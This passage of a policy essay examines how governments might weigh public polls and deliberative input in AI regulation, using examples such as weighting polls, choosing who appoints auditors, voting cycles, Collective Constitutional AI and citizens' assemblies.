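| How to test for a dangerous ability | High | Low | Low | Testers and specialists in the danger, with outside experts to check their work |
| How much time and access auditors need | High | Low | Medium | Auditors and company engineers, whose claims the regulator should check |
| Where to set the cutoff for holding back a model | High | High | Medium | Testers on what each cutoff would do; the legislature, after consulting the public, on how bad each mistake is |
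| Which systems the rules cover | Medium | High | Medium | Engineers on what a definition would include; affected groups on what it would miss |
| Which harms come first | Medium | High | Medium | The public and the people most exposed, with experts on how likely each harm is |
| How much risk is acceptable | Medium | High | High | The public, through a legislature it can remove, with experts on what more safety would cost |
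| Who appoints and pays auditors | Medium | Medium | High | Auditors and the public; companies on practical obstacles, without a veto |
| What happens after a failure | Medium | High | High | People the failure could harm, the legislature, and engineers on whether a shutdown would work |

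## How should preference data enter the decision?

Suppose a government accepts that the public should have a say in what happens to an AI company after a failed audit. Officials still have to decide whether to use a poll on the subject to notice a problem, predict a backlash or settle the matter. Evidence that is good enough for one of these uses may be far too weak for another.

### Six roles, from weakest to strongest

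Preference data have the least power when they only help officials choose which problems to investigate. This use requires varied reports more than precise estimates, because one true report is enough to justify an investigation. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. One American technical support worker described being laid off because the company wanted to use AI instead. For this purpose, it hardly matters that Claude users aren't a random sample of humanity. But the interviews can easily miss harms to people who never use a chatbot, such as rental applicants rejected by an algorithm, and whoever reads the 81,000 interviews can choose which complaints to pursue.

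Preference data has a stronger role in forecasting acceptance, because a forecast of poor acceptance can be enough to defeat a design. The evidence should be as close to behaviour as possible, which means asking how upset people would be, what they would do about it, and whether they would still support the design after hearing the arguments a campaign would use. Without this evidence, forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Support for background checks on gun buyers, for example, fell by an average of 30 points between the polls and the ballot. Forecasts also invite threats, because companies will predict strong resistance if officials give way to whoever predicts the most.

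Preference data can also help officials weight goals, for example by showing how many harmless models people would hold back to stop one dangerous one. Respondents need to understand both kinds of mistake and see actual numbers. Even then, the result can depend on arithmetic. Suppose half of respondents would accept 10 false alarms per dangerous model caught and half would accept 100. The average is 55. But if the researcher asks what fraction of a missed danger one false alarm is worth, the same people answer 1/10 and 1/100, which average 0.055, or one danger per 18 false alarms. (With more varied answers, the median avoids this problem, because turning the question upside down leaves the middle person in the middle.)

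When experts rate two designs equally, stakeholder preferences can break the tie. Fairly modest evidence is enough, as long as the survey compares those two designs directly, because a wrong choice does little harm if the designs really are equally good. But experts may rate them equally because nobody has tried either, and one could turn out much worse.

Ruling out an option because the public objects to it requires stronger evidence, since it stops officials from choosing a design that may be the best on every other ground. The objection should persist when the question is reworded, and it should come from people who understand the option and know what would replace it. In the June 2026 survey, respondents preferred a ban on local data centres to unregulated ones, but they preferred regulated ones to a ban by 47% to 38%. An official who had ruled out all data centres after the first result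 would have discarded the more popular option. If officials let the public veto options one at a time, it may also reject all of them.

The strongest role for preferences is to decide the matter. A survey shouldn't have this role, however accurate it is, because nobody authorised the respondents to decide for everyone else. A binding vote has that authority, but its outcome depends on who drafts the question. By late 2025, California had two proposed ballot initiatives on AI chatbots, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). One came from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the other from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. California's legislature generally can't amend a law passed by initiative without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it. That is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

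### How far should one poll move an estimate?

For several of these roles, an official needs to know how much to trust a single poll. A simple model compares what the official already knew with two sources of error, the wording of the question and the luck of the sample. It measures each by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + wording variance + sampling variance)

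new estimate = old estimate + weight × (poll result − old estimate)

Suppose an official's best guess is that 50% of voters support a policy, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That means the official sees roughly a two-thirds chance that true support lies between 35% and 65%. The AI Policy Institute's eight questions about federal oversight in June 2026 had a spread of about 6 points and a sampling error of about 2. The weight on one such question is

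15² / (15² + 6² + 2²) = 225 / 265 ≈ 0.85

If that question finds 67% support, the official's estimate should rise from 50% to about 64%.

Polls on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, should get much less weight. Support was 59%, 28% and 62% across the three versions of the question, a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the weight is 225 / (225 + 361 + 4), or about 0.4. An official who started with an estimate of 50% should lower it to about 42% after seeing only the Chamber of Commerce's 28%, or raise it to about 55% after seeing only the joint poll's 62%.

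These results depend on several assumptions:

- There is a true level of support to find, namely the average answer across all fair wordings. People who have no opinion until someone asks may not have one.
- The errors are independent and average out to zero. One sponsor wrote all eight June questions, so they could all lean the same way without the spread revealing it. Allowing for a sponsor's lean with a standard deviation of 10 points would cut the weight from 0.85 to 0.62.
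- The questions differ only in wording, which wasn't true of the June ones.
- The measured spread is accurate. A standard deviation based on three results is very rough.

The SB 1047 figure depends on whether the Chamber's question, with its fines on small start-ups, described the same bill as the other questions. If an official decides it didn't and drops it, the remaining results are 59% and 62%, and the weight jumps to about 0.96. The weight therefore depends mostly on which questions are judged to measure the same thing, and the formula can't make that judgement.

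The weight depends on what someone already knew as well as on the poll itself. Someone who had studied voters' views closely and had a prior standard deviation of only 5 points should give the same June question a weight of 0.38, because it would add less to what they knew. The model leaves out most other problems with surveys, such as fake respondents, automatic agreement and the gap between answers and votes.

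The weight of 0.85 reflects how well the survey captures what the public wants, not how much of the decision belongs to the public. If every adult in a country answered honestly and with full understanding, the weight would be 1. Suppose 80% of them wanted auditors to test AI systems only in the majority's language, because testing in others costs more. The official would then know exactly what most people want, but no improvement in the survey could settle whether the majority may leave the rest exposed to errors that nobody has checked for.

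### Who should appoint the auditor?

An invented example shows how the two kinds of weight work together. A government is choosing among three ways to appoint an AI company's outside auditor. The company could pick its own, a public agency could pick one, or an independent panel of experts could assign one from an approved list. The government scores each option from 0 to 10.

| Who appoints | Effectiveness | Independence | Acceptance |
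|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Agency | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Panel | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The company scores well on effectiveness because it can quickly give deep access to an auditor it trusts. Anthropic, for instance, is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The panel scores lower than the agency on independence because experts in such a small field may have worked for the companies or hope to work for them.

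Real polls offer some guidance on acceptance, though none of those below included a question about appointing auditors. The AI Policy Institute found 62% support for government-led safety standards and 24% for company-led ones, which suggests a low score for the company. The other two are harder to rank. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. But in the same month MediaPost (2026) reported a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it.

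The government then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Weights: effectiveness / independence / acceptance | Company | Agency | Panel | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 5.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | Agency |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Agency and panel tie |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 | Panel |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | Company |

The agency and the panel are equally effective, so the choice between them comes down to the agency's 2-point lead on independence and the panel's lead on acceptance. The panel wins if

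panel's lead on acceptance > 2 × (weight on independence / weight on acceptance)

With the weights in the top row, the panel would need to lead by more than 8 points on the ten-point acceptance scale. No realistic poll would show that, so the government would not need to pay for one. With the weights in the second row, the panel needs a lead of just over 2, and a poll could easily change the decision. Public opinion still couldn't help the company, because even a perfect 10 for acceptance would bring its total to only 6.8.

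In the second row, the quality of the survey can matter as much as its result. Suppose the government initially expects no difference in acceptance, and a survey then shows the panel 4 points ahead. If the survey deserves a weight of 0.85, the estimated lead is 3.4 points and the panel wins, but if it deserves 0.4, the estimated lead is 1.6 points and the agency wins. The government's 30% weight on acceptance is a normative judgment that can't be derived from a survey.

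When scores are added up, high effectiveness in the bottom row makes up for almost no independence, but an auditor that will never criticise its client is useless however much access it has. The government could prevent this by excluding any design that scores below 3 on independence. The totals also count independence twice if people like the panel only because it seems independent, so the government should check why people accept a design.

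### When preferences don't add up

Even perfect data about individuals may not reveal what the public as a whole prefers. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose people rank the three ways of appointing an auditor like this:

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Agency | Panel | Company |
| 33% | Panel | Company | Agency |
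| 32% | Company | Agency | Panel |

In head-to-head votes, the agency beats the panel with 67% of the vote, the panel beats the company with 68%, and the company beats the agency with 65%. If the government compares two designs and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let any one person always get their way.

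But the political economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't arise if the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to their own ideal point on it. Policies can be ordered this way by strictness. In the June 2026 survey, required safeguards beat both no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, and the ban beat no regulation, so there was a clear winner and no cycle. The three ways of appointing an auditor have no natural order, so Black's result doesn't rule out a cycle among them. Researchers should therefore ask people to rank all the designs, or compare every pair, before announcing that the public prefers one.

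Rankings also leave out how much people care. One remedy is quadratic voting, in which everyone gets the same number of credits and spends the square of the number of votes they cast on an issue. One vote takes 1 credit and ten votes take 100, so a person who spends 100 credits to oppose a rule can balance ten people who each spend 1 credit to support it. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to rank their spending priorities. It measures how strongly people feel relative to their other concerns, but not how much they stand to lose, because someone whom a rule could ruin gets the same number of credits as someone who merely finds it annoying.

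Officials can instead protect groups that have more to lose by judging each proposal on its support in the group that likes it least. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of such a method in the United States. Members of the public discussed how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Software drafted guidelines from the points with the most support across groups, experts revised them, and the public revised them again. Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Support for the final guidelines was 75% to 81% overall and at least 70% in every demographic group measured. Konya works for Remesh, whose platform the process used, so an independent repeat would be useful.

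Judging each option by its support in the least favourable group gives great power to whoever defines the groups. Suppose 72% of the public, 66% of the people most exposed to AI risks and 10% of AI company staff support having an agency appoint auditors. Support for having companies appoint them is 40%, 38% and 90% in the same groups. If company staff don't count as a group, the agency option wins by 66% to 38%. If they do, the company option wins by 38% to 10%, and the people the auditors are meant to check get the option they prefer, though only a minority of each other group supports it. Deciding which groups deserve this protection is a value judgement that officials have to defend openly.

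### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the principles for an AI model. Anthropic already trained its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited about 1,000 US adults who resembled the population in age, sex, income and region. It screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had gone badly.

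Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the team cut to 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and calculated a score for each statement:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution, where the score is the two groups' agreement rates multiplied together. Suppose 95% of group A but only 40% of group B agree with a statement, and group A is about twice as large, as it was in the experiment. Overall support is about 77%, but the score is only 0.38, so the statement fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

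*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form a group. If a principle would badly hurt 5% of each group and everyone else likes it, it scores 0.90.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about equally well in language and maths. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model less capable, although the researchers had no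 direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

The researchers kept much of the control. They set the threshold, merged similar statements and removed irrelevant ones. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the model's principles couldn't give it the ability to do so. They also didn't ask how to choose between conflicting principles. Huang and colleagues say this will need much more human input. Such conflicts arise constantly for a model that has to be both helpful and harmless, and the experiment left the model to resolve them.

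### What the companies did next

The public had a large role in shaping the test model but no say in which model Anthropic would sell. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that this document doesn't mention the experiment or use its lessons, and that publishing one's principles "is not the same as democratic authorization". Abiri isn't a neutral critic, since he has proposed a rival system in which the public would help write AI constitutions, but he is right that publishing principles doesn't give anyone a vote on them.

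Anthropic has held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hopes these might inform the constitution. But the company makes the decision, since *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude.

OpenAI has gone further in linking public input to its actual rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its researchers drew from these disagreements, postponed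 others and rejected the rest. It said public input was less likely to change its most basic rules than its lesser ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged individual answers rather than rules, that it didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that they didn't weigh one principle against another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes newer surveys that directly cover such trade-offs, for instance between convenience, privacy and oversight.

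These exercises all concern how a model should behave, and none gave the public a say in who inspects the company or what happens if the inspector finds a problem.

### Duties to answer

A government can keep the final decision and still give public input more force by promising to respond to it. When Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, the government promised to respond to every recommendation and to give a timetable for any referendum that followed. The assembly's work led to the 2018 referendum in which voters legalised abortion. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. The statement doesn't mention any duty for the government to respond to the assembly's recommendations.

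Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. Its parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly members who wrote them and give reasons for any it rejects.

Promising stakeholders a reasoned response to their preferences is safer than promising to follow them. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France told a citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". He then rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened others. When members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. They might have scored it higher if he had promised only to consider each proposal and explain the result.

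US federal agencies have had this kind of duty since 1946. To make most binding rules, an agency has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment in writing, and explain the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. One engineer's comment showing that a proposed test wouldn't work can therefore matter more than a million identical emails.

Public comments aren't votes, and counting them can be badly misleading. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, many of them from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The duty to publish a draft and answer objections also doesn't cover guidance documents or voluntary agreements with industry. The White House Accord isn't an agency rule, so the duty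 didn't apply to its provision letting companies hire their own auditors.

A large number of comments causes problems even when all of them are real. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI tools for summarising comments tend to lose uncommon views. In his example, 200 of 10,000 people describe how a transit plan would affect one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary files their comments under "community impact" or omits them. An agency that relies on such a summary can't answer the objections it leaves out. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments so that they can correct it.

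### Safeguards

Anyone who uses a poll in a decision should publish the full questions, in order, along with all the results. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce got its poll on SB 1047 into a Politico newsletter before publishing the full results. Readers could see how one-sided the question was only after The American Prospect obtained the wording.

Governments should also say what they will do with the results before they see them, because otherwise they can choose whichever wording gives the result they like. If the public is evenly split between two designs and a government tests three wordings on separate samples, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one will put its favourite ahead. A government choosing who appoints auditors could announce beforehand that it will pick the panel if the panel leads by 5 points in all three versions, and will otherwise follow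 its experts' advice. It would also have to say which of the six roles the poll will play, so that respondents don't think an advisory poll is binding.

If officials depart from what people asked for, they should explain why. Weinberg calls for auditable records showing how an institution weighted each contribution or why it discarded it. A useful explanation names the fact or value that decided the matter so that critics can challenge it, which a statement like "We considered all views carefully" does not. For example, if officials say they chose an agency over a panel because panel members would have come from the companies they oversee, critics can see that better rules on conflicts of interest might change the outcome.

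Finally, a government should survey stakeholders again once the institution exists. Companies that signed the Accord are due to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, so a survey before then would provide a baseline. With 1,000 people in each survey, the government would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in support of just over 6 percentage points. By the later survey, some auditors and engineers will have seen what happens when an audit finds a problem, so interviews with them will be more useful than their earlier guesses.

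The later answers need careful reading too, because status quo bias means that rising support might reflect habit rather than good audits. Researchers can reduce this bias by again asking people to compare the arrangement with real alternatives, and by telling them how many faults the auditors found and how many the companies fixed. The government should also set the review date in advance, because the people running an institution that is doing badly will seldom think it is the right time for a review.
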